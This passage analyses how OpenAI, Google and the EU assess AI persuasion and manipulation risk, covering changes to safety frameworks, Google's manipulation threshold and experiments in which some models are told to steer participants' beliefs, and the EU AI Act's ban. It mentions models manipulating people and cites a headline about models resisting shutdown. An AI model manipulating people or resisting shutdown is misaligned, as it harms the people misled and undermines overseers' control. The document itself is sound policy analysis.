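AI companies publish frameworks that describe which model abilities would be dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four such risks, on a scale from low to critical. According to Chen and colleagues, it rated its o1 model a medium risk mainly because people judged the model's messages to be persuasive, not because the messages had changed their minds. These tests were a poor match for the evidence discussed here, since how persuasive people judge a message to be is barely related to whether it changes their minds.

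OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company concluded that persuasion does not fit. By this definition, a manipulated election would count only if it led to harm on that scale. The Arup theft would not count, nor would all the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2024 combined.

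OpenAI still restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its products and investigates influence operations, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Some critics objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The measured effects are far from catastrophic, which gives OpenAI's decision some support. But almost all of them come from competitive settings, so they don't establish what one-sided control could do.

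Google moved in the opposite direction, adding a category for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how many points or votes would count as substantial.

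Under the definition, Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. This comes close to measuring the added effect, though a campaign choosing between two ads needs a narrower comparison. The threshold also covers only changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, it would not apply to a generated ad, however persuasive, because viewers never interact with the model that made it.

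Google's threshold doesn't specify an effect size, but its experiments could supply one. In the experiments that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign the participants to a model or to a baseline without AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behavior. Only some of the models are explicitly instructed to steer people, so the researchers can examine how well a model manipulates and how readily it tries.

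The European Union bans some manipulative AI systems and also requires companies to assess a list of risks. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior, if the distortion impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban depends on the technique and the harm, it would not cover an ad that moves many voters with an honest argument, but it might cover a deepfake used to rob one person.

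Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, the makers of the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition includes persuasion or personalized targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. OpenAI, which removed this risk from its own framework, agreed to assess it for Europe by signing the code. But each company defines the level of risk it will accept, and the code sets no minimum effect on beliefs, votes or purchases.
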